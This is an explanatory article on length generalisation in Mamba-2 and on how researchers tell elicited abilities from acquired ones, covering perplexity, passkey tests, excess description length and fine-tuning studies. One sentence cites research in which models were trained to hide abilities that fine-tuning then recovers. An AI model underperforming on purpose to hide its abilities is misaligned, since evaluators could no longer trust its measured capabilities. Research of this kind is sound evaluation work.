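# Latent capabilities and length generalisation: can short post-training unlock it in Mamba and other language models?

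## State-space models, length generalisation and post-training

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Developers train it on sequences of some fixed length, and many models predict badly on longer texts. Length generalisation is, roughly, the ability to keep predicting well on them. Researchers have studied it closely in state-space models, a family of networks that read a text piece by piece into a memory of constant size. Mamba (2023) and its successor Mamba-2 (2024) are the best known, and their design doesn't limit how much text they can read.

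In practice, the public Mamba-2 models predict text very poorly beyond 2,048 tokens (about 8,000 characters of English), the length of the sequences they were trained on. In *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025) trained these models a little further, and the only change they made to the training procedure was to the memory contents each sequence started from. After 100 steps, the models' predictions stayed steady on ordinary text up to 32,000 tokens, and after 500 steps, up to 128,000. In a companion post of the same title, Gu's research group, Goomba Lab, calls the original models "virtually useless" beyond 2,048 tokens. Such a quick repair raises the question of whether the models had the ability all along or learned it in those few hundred steps.

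### Tokens, weights and training steps

A language model reads text as tokens, each a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark from a fixed vocabulary. The weights are the network's adjustable numbers, and the public Mamba-2 models have between 130 million and 2.7 billion of them. Pretraining sets the weights from scratch. At each step, a program runs the model over a batch of text, checks the probability the model gave to each token that came next, and shifts all the weights slightly to raise those probabilities. Post-training here means any shorter training that follows, though many developers use the word only for the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

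Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, pretrained Mamba-2 on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a large public text collection, in batches of half a million tokens (a million for the two largest models). The later post-training steps also used half a million tokens each, so 100 steps come to 50 million tokens, or 0.017% of pretraining, and 500 steps come to 250 million, or 0.083%. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu round these percentages to 0.02% and 0.1%. Even the shorter run amounts to about 24,000 full-length sequences, which is enough to learn something from, so the small percentage does not by itself show that post-training unlocked an ability the model already had.

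Perplexity is the usual measure of how well a language model predicts text. It is calculated by averaging the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that came next, then raising e to that average. A model that gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to three correct tokens has a perplexity of 4, the same as if it had chosen among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower is better, and 1 is perfect. On held-out text from the Pile, Dao and Gu measured 10.48 for the smallest Mamba-2 model and 6.09 for the largest.

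### The recurrence

At the heart of a state-space model are two equations:

h_t = A_t h_(t-1) + B_t x_t

y_t = C_t h_t

Here x_t is a number that the network computes from the token at position t, h_t is the state after that token, and y_t is the output. The state is an array of numbers and the recurrence's only record of earlier inputs. It is zero before the first token. A_t determines how much of the old state is kept, B_t how the new input enters, and C_t how the output is read from the state. Each layer runs many such recurrences side by side, and the public Mamba-2 models have between 24 and 64 layers.

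In earlier state-space models A, B and C were the same at every position, so a filler word and a crucial name went into memory on equal terms. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, made the recurrence depend on the input. The model computes a positive number Δ_t, the step size, afresh for each token:

Δ_t = softplus(w · u_t + b), where softplus(z) = ln(1 + e^z)

The vector u_t is the layer's representation of the current token, and w and b are learned weights. From the step size follows the retention strength:

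α_t = exp(a Δ_t)

where a is a learned negative number that does not change from token to token. Because a is negative and Δ_t positive, α_t always lies between 0 and 1. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stuffed Mamba*, gave it the name "memory retention strength". In Mamba each entry of the state can have its own value of a, while in Mamba-2 one retention strength applies to a whole block of the state, known as a head, so that A_t amounts to multiplication by the single number α_t.

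The step size also scales the new input. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) writes the Mamba-2 update as h_t = α_t h_(t-1) + Δ_t B_t x_t, which is the first equation above with Δ_t factored out of B_t. A large step size therefore erases more of the old state and writes the current token more strongly, while a small one leaves the state nearly unchanged. The name "step size" comes from the theory behind these models, which treats the recurrence as a differential equation sampled at intervals. A large Δ_t corresponds to exposing the system to the current input for longer.

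The smallest possible case fits on paper. With one number in the state, a = −1 and B = 1, Gu and Dao prove that the recurrence becomes h_t = α_t h_(t-1) + (1 − α_t) x_t. (The input's weight is 1 − α_t here because the theorem solves the differential equation exactly; the released code uses the approximation Δ_t.) Suppose a model reads "Paris", "um", "Rome", with made-up values for the inputs and step sizes:

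| Token | x_t | Δ_t | α_t | New state h_t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 10 | 1.61 | 0.20 | 0.20 × 0 + 0.80 × 10 = 8 |
| um | 3 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 × 8 + 0.05 × 3 = 7.75 |
| Rome | −4 | 2.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 × 7.75 + 0.90 × (−4) = −2.825 |

The state keeps 95% of its value after "um" but only 10% after "Rome", so the 8 that "Paris" contributed shrinks to 0.95 × 0.10 × 8 = 0.76 by the end. At any length, what remains of a token is its original contribution times the product of the retention strengths of all later tokens.

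Those products shrink fast. With a steady retention strength of 0.999, 13% of a token's contribution remains after 2,048 further tokens and practically nothing after 131,072. At 0.99999, 27% still remains after 131,072 tokens. To carry a fact across a book-length text, a head must therefore keep its retention strength extremely close to 1 on nearly every token in between.

### Transformers and the matter of position

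The transformer, the design behind most large language models, instead stores a representation of every token so far in its attention layers and compares each new token with all of them. As Gu and Dao put it, attention does not compress its context. Goomba Lab's *On the Tradeoffs of SSMs and Transformers* likens the transformer to a database and the state-space model to a brain, which keeps a blurred summary of what it takes in. A transformer's memory use grows with the length of the text, and the total computation needed to process the text grows with the square of its length. A head in the 130-million-weight Mamba-2 model keeps 128 × 64 = 8,192 numbers whether it has processed ten tokens or a million. Because of this fixed memory size, companies such as NVIDIA and Tencent now combine Mamba-2 layers with attention layers in large hybrid models.

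Most transformers also need explicit information about each token's position, and a text longer than the training length contains positions not seen in training. Lahoti and colleagues trained several models with 1.5 billion parameters on sequences of about 2,000 tokens, then tested whether they could find an item planted in a longer text. On the simplest version of the task, their transformer scored 100% at 2,048 tokens and 0% at 4,096. They suggest that its position encoding may be the cause. Their Mamba-2 model's score also fell substantially, from 99.6% to 62%, but much less than the transformer's.

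The recurrence does not depend on a token's position. Token 50,000 goes through the same arithmetic as token 50, with the same weights, and the state is the only information the model carries forward from earlier tokens. An update that works once therefore ought to keep working at any length. Early evidence supported this expectation. Gu and Dao trained a two-layer Mamba on 256-token sequences in a toy task where the model must recall what followed a given token earlier in the sequence (having seen "Harry Potter", it should answer the next "Harry" with "Potter"). The model then solved the task perfectly at 1,048,576 tokens, about 4,000 times the training length, while no competing method got beyond twice the training length.

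That experiment, though, used a vocabulary of 16 tokens, and the model had only one thing to remember. Full language models built on the same recurrence do fail on long texts. This can happen even if the update rule does not depend on position, because the state it updates depends on all the preceding text, and after a long text the state can take values that never occurred in training.

### Length robustness and length generalisation

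An average over a whole text hides the place where a model goes wrong. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu therefore average over many texts at a single position, which gives the position-wise perplexity:

perplexity(t) = exp( E[ −log q(x_t | x_0, …, x_(t-1)) ] )

Here x_t is the token at position t, q is the probability the model gives it based on all the preceding tokens, and E is the average over texts. A good model's curve, plotted against t, falls at first as context builds up and then levels off. The curves of the public Mamba-2 models turn sharply upward some way past t = 2,048.

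They build a formal definition from this quantity. Let p* be the lowest position-wise perplexity within the training length, and t* the position where the model reaches it. The model "length generalizes" up to position T if its perplexity is no higher than p* everywhere from t* to T. A measured curve is never quite flat, so any practical use of this definition has to allow some tolerance above p*.

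The larger difficulty is that a model can meet the definition without being able to use information from further back than the training length. A model that discards each token as soon as 2,048 newer ones have arrived would be in the same situation at position 100,000 as at position 2,048. Its curve would stay level indefinitely, so it would meet the definition, slack included, but it could not name a character who appeared only on the first page. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu raise this possibility themselves, and Goomba Lab's post on the work distinguishes length robustness from length generalisation. Length robustness means predicting no worse beyond the training length than within it. Length generalisation also requires that the model can use information from further back than the training length. Despite its name, the formal definition captures only length robustness.

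The distinction matters in practice because most words in ordinary text depend mainly on the few sentences before them. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) compares models built for long inputs with LLaMA2, whose window is only 4,096 tokens, and reports similar perplexities, although LLaMA2 cannot handle long texts. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) cites two other groups who found that perplexity on long texts did not track comprehension of them. It also describes LongPPL, a modified metric that scores only tokens whose prediction depends on the long context and that correlates well with performance on long tasks. This suggests that the problem is averaging over all tokens, since the few that need distant information have little effect on the average.

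*How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) gives a starker example. It tested Llama-2-7B, a transformer with a training length of 4,096 tokens, on an arithmetic task using position interpolation, which rescales the positions in a long text to fit the range seen in training. At 16,384 tokens, interpolation cut overall perplexity from over 100 to 15.38, but perplexity on the answer digits was about 16, worse than the 10 expected from guessing uniformly among ten digits.

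### Passkey retrieval

A true test of length generalisation must require the model to use a distant fact. The most common such test is passkey retrieval, which Mohtashami and Jaggi introduced in *Landmark Attention* (2023). The text begins with a warning that it contains an important piece of information, then repeats the same few filler sentences about green grass and blue sky for as long as the tester likes. A sentence somewhere in the filler gives a passkey, and the text ends with a request for it. The passkey usually has five digits, so a blind guess succeeds about once in 100,000 tries.

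Testers vary the length of the text and the depth of the key, which is the fraction of the text before it. In a text of 16,000 tokens, a key at depth 0.95 lies 800 tokens before the question, well inside the training length, so finding it shows only that the model can still use recent text. Finding a key at depth 0.1 is stronger evidence of length generalisation, because that key lies 14,400 tokens back.

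Chen and colleagues ran the passkey test on the public Mamba-2 models. All but the smallest were nearly perfect up to 8,000 tokens. Beyond 16,000 tokens, accuracy was poor or zero at every model size, and the models failed to retrieve even passkeys close to the question. Chen and colleagues give the training length as 8,000 tokens, but Buitrago Ruiz and Gu give it as 2,048. Gu helped design Mamba-2, so 2,048 is more likely to be correct. If so, the released models could already retrieve a passkey from well beyond their training length without post-training, which is modest evidence of a latent ability.

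The test requires the model to remember very little. Five digits carry less than 17 bits of information, and the repetitive filler contains almost nothing else worth keeping. Success shows that the state can retain one conspicuous fact over a long input. It is weak evidence about reading a contract or a novel, where thousands of details must fit in the same state.

Training on the task also matters. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu report that a Mamba-2 model with 780 million weights finds the key perfectly in texts of 256,000 tokens, but only after 1,000 steps of training on short versions of the task. Such training might work by elicitation, which makes a model show an ability that its weights already support, or by acquisition, which changes the weights to support a new ability. Goomba Lab sums up the post-training results by crediting recurrent models with "an unrealised potential". Though it sounds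 like elicitation, the phrase fits acquisition equally well, since an architecture can be capable of something that a particular set of weights does not yet support.

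## How elicitation is defined and measured against acquisition

Suppose a language model scores 0% on a multiplication test and nearly 100% after post-training. Post-training may have taught it to multiply, which is acquisition. Or the model may already have multiplied correctly but written its answers in words, which the marking program counted as wrong, so post-training only had to elicit digits. The scores are the same either way. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) argue more generally, in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, that researchers who compare only demonstrated behaviour may be unable to tell a latent ability from an absent one.

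Telling elicitation from acquisition requires further measurement, and there are two main proposals. One is to test what the model could already produce before post-training, given enough attempts. The other is to measure how much information the model takes from its training data.

### Accessible support

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) defines a model's accessible support as the set of behaviours it can produce in practice, within finite budgets of sampling and search. Post-training counts as elicitation if it makes behaviours in this set more reliable, and as acquisition, which the paper calls "capability creation", if it enlarges the set. The definition is limited to what a model can produce in practice because a language model gives every token a probability above zero. It can therefore produce any text in principle,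 and without the limit every ability would count as latent.

The type of training does not determine whether a capability was elicited or acquired. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to predict sample answers, and answers from a stronger model can teach it abilities it lacked. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers and makes the high-scoring ones more likely, so it may only amplify answers that the model already gave occasionally.

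Li and Liu describe that amplification with a standard formula. Let p0(y|x) be the probability that the base model (the model before post-training) gives answer y to prompt x, q(y|x) the probability after post-training, and R(x,y) the reward. Reinforcement learning often looks for the q that maximises

E_q[R(x,y)] − β KL(q ‖ p0)

The first term is the average reward. KL is the average of ln(q/p0) under q and grows as the new model departs from the base model, and β sets the price of departing. To find the best q, differentiate with respect to each q(y|x), with a multiplier λ to keep the probabilities adding up to 1:

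R(x,y) − β [ln(q(y|x)/p0(y|x)) + 1] − λ = 0

Solving for q gives

q*(y|x) = p0(y|x) exp(R(x,y)/β) / Z(x), or q*(y|x) ∝ p0(y|x) exp(R(x,y)/β)

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to 1. Each answer keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that depends on its reward.

Suppose a base model answers a question correctly once in a thousand tries, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The optimal model is right 13% of the time at β = 0.2 and 96% of the time at β = 0.1. The correct answer has gone from rare to usual, although the base model could already give it. If the correct answer had started at a probability of 10^(−30), it would still be far too rare to ever appear at β = 0.1.

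Supervised training has no explicit reward, but Li and Liu fit it into the formula by using β ln(p_demo/p0) as the reward, where p_demo is the distribution of the sample answers. The formula then gives q* = p_demo for any target distribution, provided p0 is above zero wherever p_demo is, so it can't distinguish elicitation from acquisition without the notion of accessible support. This matters for Mamba-2 because its post-training is ordinary next-token prediction.

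Li and Liu distinguish four regimes, according to how hard the behaviour was to reach beforehand:

| Regime | Behaviour before post-training | What post-training has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration-covered elicitation | Appears readily under ordinary sampling | Make it consistent, as with following instructions or keeping to a format |
| Tail reweighting | Rare, but turns up among many samples | Make the rare answers common |
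| Barrier-crossing discovery | Lies behind a series of improbable intermediate steps | Get past them with search, tools or rewards for partial progress |
| Unsupported | Has no probability under the base model | Bring in new information or a different design, since there is nothing to amplify |

Tail reweighting is the form of elicitation most easily mistaken for acquisition, because it can raise scores sharply. On this view, the strong cases of reinforcement learning creating an ability belong under barrier-crossing discovery.

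The line between those two regimes is less firm than the table suggests. If a solution needs ten steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time, a complete solution has a probability of one in ten billion. A thousand samples would almost certainly not include one, but a large enough number would. Li and Liu accept that where the line falls depends on the model, sampling method, evaluation and computing budget. They offer accessible support as a diagnostic idea with no single correct estimator.

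### How the budget moves the boundary

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, turned a similar idea into something countable. They sample n answers to each question and count the question as within the model's support if at least one answer passes an automatic check. If a single answer is correct with probability s, the chance of counting the question is

1 − (1 − s)^n

If a model has a probability s = 0.001 of answering a question correctly on each independent sample, its chance of at least one correct answer is 0.1% with one sample, 63% with 1,000 and 98% with 4,096. With n samples, questions with s far below 1/n will usually look impossible for the model.

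Their results show that whether training appears to add a new ability depends heavily on n, the number of attempts per question. They compared ProRL, a model trained by reinforcement learning, with the 1.5-billion-weight model it started from. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL answered 96% of questions correctly at the first attempt and the base model 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts per question. On a leg-counting task, ProRL led by 28% to 4% with one attempt, but the base model led by 40% to 30% with 1,024.

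The total number of problems a model can solve can also fall even as it becomes able to solve new ones. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked which problems a model could solve within 256 attempts as reinforcement learning went on. Some problems it previously couldn't solve became solvable, while others it had been able to solve no longer were.

A model can fail every sampled attempt at a problem and still be able to solve it occasionally. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) tested a vision-language model on maze navigation. On the harder mazes, the base model's success rate stayed at 0% up to 512 samples, from which the paper infers that the model would never produce a valid solution, however many samples were drawn. But 512 failures on one maze only rule out, with 95% confidence, a success rate above about 0.6%. A model that solved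 the maze once in 10,000 tries would nearly always fail all 512 times.

A larger sampling budget makes success by luck more likely. Wu and colleagues warn that even infrequent false acceptances can affect the count when there are many samples. In passkey retrieval, for example, a program that guesses five-digit numbers without reading the text would hit the key at least once in 100,000 tries about 63% of the time, and at that budget retrieval would be within its accessible support.

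One way round the problem is to report a curve instead of a boundary. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines a coverage profile, which measures, for each N, how often the model gives a good answer at most 1/N of the probability that a target distribution gives it. The paper proves that a low value is necessary and sufficient for success when someone draws about N answers and keeps the best. The profile accounts for the sampling budget, but it also depends on the target probabilities, which are unknown for most real tasks. In practice, therefore, a claim of latency based on sampling means little unless it comes with the number of samples and a way of checking them.

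### Excess description length

Donoway and colleagues measure the training process itself, using an idea from data compression. Under an ideal code, an outcome to which a model gives probability p takes −log2 p bits to transmit, so an outcome with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit and one with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits. This length is also the model's loss on that outcome, so better predictions give a shorter message.

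Imagine that Alice has 1,000 questions with their correct answers, known as labels, and Bob has only the questions. Both hold identical copies of a model and have agreed on exactly how to train it. Alice encodes the first label using the model's current prediction and sends it. Bob decodes it, and both update their copies on that example. They go on in the same way to the end, when Bob has every label and an identically trained model. The length of Alice's whole message is

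MDL = Σ ℓ(θ_(i−1); x_i, y_i), for i = 1 to n

where ℓ is the loss in bits, x_i and y_i are the question and label in example i, and θ_(i−1) stands for the weights before the update on that example. (MDL stands for minimum description length.)

Part of this message is information the model can reuse, and part is detail that no amount of training on these examples would have let it predict. To estimate the unpredictable part, take the finished model's average loss on fresh test examples, L_test(θ*), and multiply by n. What remains is the excess description length:

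EDL = MDL − n L_test(θ*) = Σ [ℓ(θ_(i−1); x_i, y_i) − L_test(θ*)]

For each training example, EDL measures how much worse the model did just before updating on it than the finished model does on new examples, then adds up these differences. Training may go through the data several times, but only the first pass counts.

Two models could both start with a loss of 3 bits per example and finish with a test loss of 0.5 bits, but learn at different rates. One might have a loss of 3 bits for the first five examples and 0.5 bits from then on, while the other improves steadily over all 1,000 examples.

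| | Sudden improvement | Steady improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Message length (MDL) | 5 × 3 + 995 × 0.5 = 512.5 bits | 1,000 × 1.75 = 1,750 bits |
| Cost under the finished model | 1,000 × 0.5 = 500 bits | 1,000 × 0.5 = 500 bits |
| EDL | 12.5 bits | about 1,250 bits |

A before-and-after test would not distinguish these models, but their EDLs differ by a factor of 100. Donoway and colleagues treat an EDL that is small relative to the improvement as a sign of elicitation, and a large one as a sign of acquisition, which they call teaching. *Bits That Count* (2026) applied the measure to real models and found that elicitation needs orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance.

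The comparison is fair only if both models train in the same way. With a much lower learning rate (the setting that controls how far each update moves the weights), the first model would improve more slowly and its EDL would rise, even though its initial abilities were the same. Donoway and colleagues acknowledge that EDL depends on the training procedure and recommend holding it fixed. Even with a fixed procedure, 12.5 bits is small only by comparison, because the theory sets no threshold at which elicitation ends.

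### Toy models of EDL

Donoway and colleagues work through several simplified cases, starting with random labels. If each label is chosen at random from eight options, a sensible model gives each option a probability of 1/8, so Alice needs 3 bits per label and 3,000 bits for 1,000 labels. The model may memorise them all, but new random labels still take 3 bits each, so EDL is 3,000 − 3,000 = 0. EDL therefore doesn't count effort or memorisation. It can be negative if memorising makes the model overconfident and raises its test loss.

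At the other extreme, one example can be enough. A model asked "What is 2 + 2?" might reasonably reply "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem". It can already give each kind of answer, and a single example shows which kind the task calls for. In an idealised version with eight possible rules, each predicting a different label, one example carries 3 bits and identifies the rule. The information two variables share never exceeds the entropy of either, so the same paper is wrong to suggest that a yes-or-no label can on average reveal more about the rule than the label's own entropy of at most 1 bit. An individual label can still carry many bits if the model gave it a very low probability.

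Acquisition looks different when a task has many separate parts. Suppose it involves K concepts, that the model learns each one the first time it appears, and that learning one saves Δ bits on every later example of it. Expected EDL after n examples is then approximately

K Δ [1 − (1 + n/K) exp(−n/K)]

With 100 concepts and Δ = 2.5 bits, EDL per example is about 0.12 bits after 10 examples, 0.75 after 179 and 0.25 after 1,000. It rises while the model is still meeting new concepts and falls once most examples repeat old ones. In elicitation, by contrast, Donoway and colleagues expect EDL per example to fall from the start, because the first few examples produce most of the improvement. The shape of the curve therefore helps distinguish elicitation from acquisition. Total EDL after 10 examples is only about 1.2 bits because the model has learned very little so far. A low EDL therefore points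 to elicitation only if performance has improved a lot.

Learning a format can be mistaken for elicitation. If every response must begin "The answer is", a model learns those words within a few examples and its average loss drops sharply. EDL per example may then fall early, as it does in elicitation, even though the model has yet to learn how to find the answers. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself, or teaching the format beforehand.

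### Applying the measures to longer text

EDL compares training examples with test examples from the same distribution, whereas length generalisation concerns texts longer than those used in training. A Mamba-2 model already predicts ordinary 2,048-token sequences well, so further training on such sequences would hardly lower its loss on them. EDL would therefore be close to zero, even if the same training had greatly changed the model's predictions at position 100,000. It would be a mistake to call that elicitation, because the calculation doesn't include predictions at that position. The mismatch is smaller in the experiments by Buitrago Ruiz and Gu, where sequences started from altered memory contents that could resemble those of a long text.

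A researcher could instead measure the loss at position 100,000 before every update and add up its excess over the final value. This would show how quickly training on short texts improves prediction on long ones. But it would no longer count the bits learned from the training labels, because the model never trained on the tokens whose loss is being summed. The proof that EDL is non-negative on average would also no longer apply, because it assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution.

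Averaging makes EDL, like perplexity, less sensitive to gains on a small share of tokens. In another of the toy models, a rule that saves Δ bits on a fraction π of inputs improves the average loss by πΔ. If one token in a thousand depends on something more than 2,048 tokens back, and using it saves 2 bits, the average gain is 0.002 bits per token. To detect such a change, EDL would have to cover only the tokens that need distant information, as LongPPL does for perplexity.

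The criterion of accessible support also needs adapting, because whether a capability was already accessible depends on what help the model is allowed. Feeding the original Mamba-2 models only the most recent 2,048 tokens keeps their predictions reasonably steady. If that is allowed, length robustness was already achievable without post-training, but full length generalisation was not, at least by this method. A claim that post-training elicited "length generalisation" should therefore specify which of the two it means and what help the model was allowed before post-training.

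### Whether little training implies a latent ability

A low step count is weak evidence that the model already had the ability, because the effect of a step depends on the learning rate and on how much text it covers. The 100-step run covered 50 million tokens. At the smallest Mamba-2 model's perplexity of 10.48, each token takes log2(10.48) ≈ 3.4 bits to encode, so Alice would need about 170 million bits, or 21 megabytes, to send them all. Most of that is the unpredictable detail of particular texts, which EDL would subtract, but the model could still have absorbed a great deal of new information from a message of that size.

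Another popular measure is the number of weights that training changes. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights can recover up to half of the gain from full fine-tuning. But a count of weights can exaggerate the information involved. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) discusses a method that compresses fine-tuning changes to about 1 bit per weight. For a model with 3 billion weights, that is still 3 billion bits, whereas the paper's largest fine-tuning dataset takes up about 30 million bits.

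They propose a common scale for examples, changed weights and prompts. The complexity of a task T at performance δ, given a model with weights θ, is the length of the shortest program that reaches δ with access to the model:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P with access to θ ≥ δ }

The program may contain compressed training examples, new weights or a prompt, all of which count towards its length in bits. A program of only 4,358 bits, about the size of a short paragraph, raised the open model Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2% on a set of school mathematics problems. Such lengths are upper limits on the true minimum, which nobody can compute. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled cut-off below which an adaptation counts as superficial, so they report the whole trade-off between length and performance.

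A short program is impressive only if the task is hard without the model. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers fits in one line of code. If a few hundred bits enabled a model to carry it out, the method could have come entirely from those bits. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore define the information that a model contains about a task as a difference:

I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

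where C(T_δ) is the length of the shortest program that does without the model. They could not measure that term, since it would mean finding the shortest program for solving, say, school mathematics problems from scratch.

Predicting English takes an enormous amount of information, which pretraining clearly supplied, but the additional rule needed on long texts may be very simple, such as "ignore everything older than 2,048 tokens". A model with no latent ability to handle long texts might learn something like this rule from scratch in 100 steps. Quick success is therefore consistent with both elicitation and acquisition, at least for length robustness.

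As a control, Vergara-Browne and colleagues applied the same adaptation methods to a version of Olmo3-7B with random weights. Its best score on the mathematics problems was 1.1%, against 67.6% for the pretrained version, so the adaptation data alone could not account for the higher score. The same control would be less informative for length generalisation, because it cannot separate an ability from its prerequisites. A Mamba-2 model with random weights would surely fail to predict 32,000-token texts after 100 training steps, if only because it would not yet have learned English.

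## Evidence that fine-tuning can expose abilities already in the weights

Small, purpose-built models allow a sharper test than random weights do, because the experimenters know what the weights contain before fine-tuning. Several groups have used such models to study fine-tuning, which is post-training on a narrower set of data than in pretraining. They found that brief fine-tuning can restore an ability the model already had, but that learning a task quickly is not, on its own, reliable evidence that the model already had the ability.

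### Counting letters and writing plot twists

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, compiled some transformers from a written program, so that the weights carried out a known algorithm, and trained others on strings from an artificial grammar. In the main experiment, a small transformer learned during pretraining to count how many times a named letter, usually *a*, occurred in a string. The researchers then fine-tuned it for 10,000 steps to count *b* instead. In one version of the fine-tuning data, every string contained one more *b* than *a*, so the model could get the right answer by counting *a* and adding one.

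Models that had seldom counted *b* in pretraining seem to have relied on the one-letter difference, since they answered well only on strings that had it. Their earlier ability to count *a* survived. When Jain and colleagues removed 5 to 15 neurons, the model could count *a* again and got worse at counting *b*. A linear probe, a simple formula fitted to a network's internal activations, could also still recover the number of *a*'s. Jain and colleagues call the small, localised change that fine-tuning added a "wrapper". The effect was clearest when the learning rate was a hundredth of its pretraining value. At a tenth, the probe recovered less from these models.

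Jain and colleagues also retrained the models on their original task, counting *a*. Where *b* had made up at least 10% of the counting examples in pretraining, the model counted *a* well again within 100 to 1,000 steps. Where *b* had made up only 0.1%, recovery took about 3,000 steps. A comparison model that had learned in pretraining to count *b* instead of *a* needed 4,500 steps, and succeeded only at the higher learning rate. Recovery in 100 steps is much faster than that, but recovery in 3,000 is not, even though that model had also been able to count *a* before fine-tuning. Either fine-tuning had partly erased its ability, or the ability had survived but was slow to return.

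A second experiment used language models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned the models to stop writing plot twists and then trained them to write twists again. The control was a model that had seen no stories with twists in pretraining. One of the fine-tuned models started level with it:

| Share of stories with a twist | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
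|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning had removed twists | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| No twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The two models behaved alike at the start but differed in what their weights contained, and a before-and-after test cannot distinguish such models. Their learning speeds did differ, but the control also rose from 12% to 31% in 30 steps, so the other model's fast early gain would have proved little without that comparison.

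Fine-tuning can also recover abilities that researchers have deliberately trained models to hide. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) recommends using fine-tuning in evaluations wherever possible.

### Abilities that appear before prompts can reach them

All the models that Jain and colleagues fine-tuned had shown the ability before they stopped showing it. The public Mamba-2 models never predicted text well at position 100,000, so they are closer to the image generators that Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) studied in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*. They trained a diffusion model, a type of network that turns a description into a picture, on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles. They then asked it for a small blue circle, a combination absent from the training data.

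Park and colleagues saved copies of the model during training and made the request in three ways. The first used the ordinary description. The second exaggerated the colour, for instance by changing the red, green and blue values from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7). The third kept the ordinary description but changed the network's internal activations, adding or subtracting the component that represented a concept such as "blue". With the ordinary description, some of the five training runs reached nearly 100% accuracy after about 8,000 steps, while the others failed. With either of the other methods, all five runs succeeded from about 6,000 steps.

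The altered activations could not have produced the right circle by themselves. The same alterations did not work before about step 6,000, so the model must have learned something by then that they relied on. For at least the next 2,000 steps, the model had a latent capability in the strict sense, but it still lacked a link between the description and its own representation of colour and size. Park and colleagues tested this by putting the finished model's description-processing module into earlier copies. In runs where the finished model could respond to ordinary descriptions, the earlier copies then drew the right circle from about the same step as with the other methods.

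A model can gain an ability long before ordinary prompts elicit it. On CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities, a model trained without pictures of women in hats still could not produce one from an ordinary description after two million steps. When Park and colleagues altered its activations, it could, with accuracy rising at around 500,000 steps. They acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from coloured shapes 32 pixels wide. The same design applies to length. If changing a Mamba-2 model's inputs or state, but not its weights, made it handle long text, that would be strong evidence of a latent ability.

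Later work also found sudden learning in models trained on text. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) tracked Pythia language models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights, through ten training runs per size. Abilities appeared abruptly when a model learned the attention patterns that a task needs, and the timing varied at random. The model acquires a new ability in these jumps, because the necessary computation forms at that moment. A sudden improvement during brief post-training could also come from acquiring a new ability.

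Onda, Bailey and Farrell (2026), in *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning*, add that an ability can appear and then fade during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned six models that match images with text, and measured how well the models could match a picture to a description that left out the name of the thing shown. In one run on bird photographs, training on names alone first raised this score on unfamiliar birds, but the gain almost disappeared as training continued, so a test only at the end would have missed it. With a method that weakened the models' reliance on names, the median score on a standard image collection rose from 29.9% to 44.6%. Onda and colleagues count any rise above the pretrained score as acquisition, though elicitation would also raise the score.

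### Training a handful of weights

If the ability is already in the weights, a very small change should be enough to bring it out. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, which found that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights could recover up to half of the gain from full fine-tuning, put this to the test across many tasks and model families. It measures

share recovered = (score with few weights trained − original score) / (score after full fine-tuning − original score)

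If a model scores 40% before fine-tuning and 80% after full fine-tuning, a score of 60% recovers half the gap. Recovering 95% of the gap required training thousands to tens of thousands of weights, a tiny fraction of the weights in a model with billions. The share recovered followed an S-shaped (logistic) curve as the number of trained weights grew. These counts are upper bounds, since a better choice of weights might recover as much with fewer.

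Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went further with reinforcement learning. Their method changes each weight matrix W of a model to

W' = W + U Σ (v_1 P_1 + … + v_u P_u) Vᵀ

Here U, Σ and V describe the strongest directions in which the original matrix acts, and the P's are fixed random matrices. Only the numbers v_1 to v_u are trainable, and many matrices can share them. Training 13 such numbers raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion weights, from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Training 120 raised it to 95%.

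Thirteen 16-bit numbers hold 208 bits, the size of 26 characters of plain text. The training could not have added more information than that to the weights, and that is too little to teach arithmetic. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge was already in the weights and that only the style had to change, perhaps towards longer answers, which tend to improve results in mathematics.

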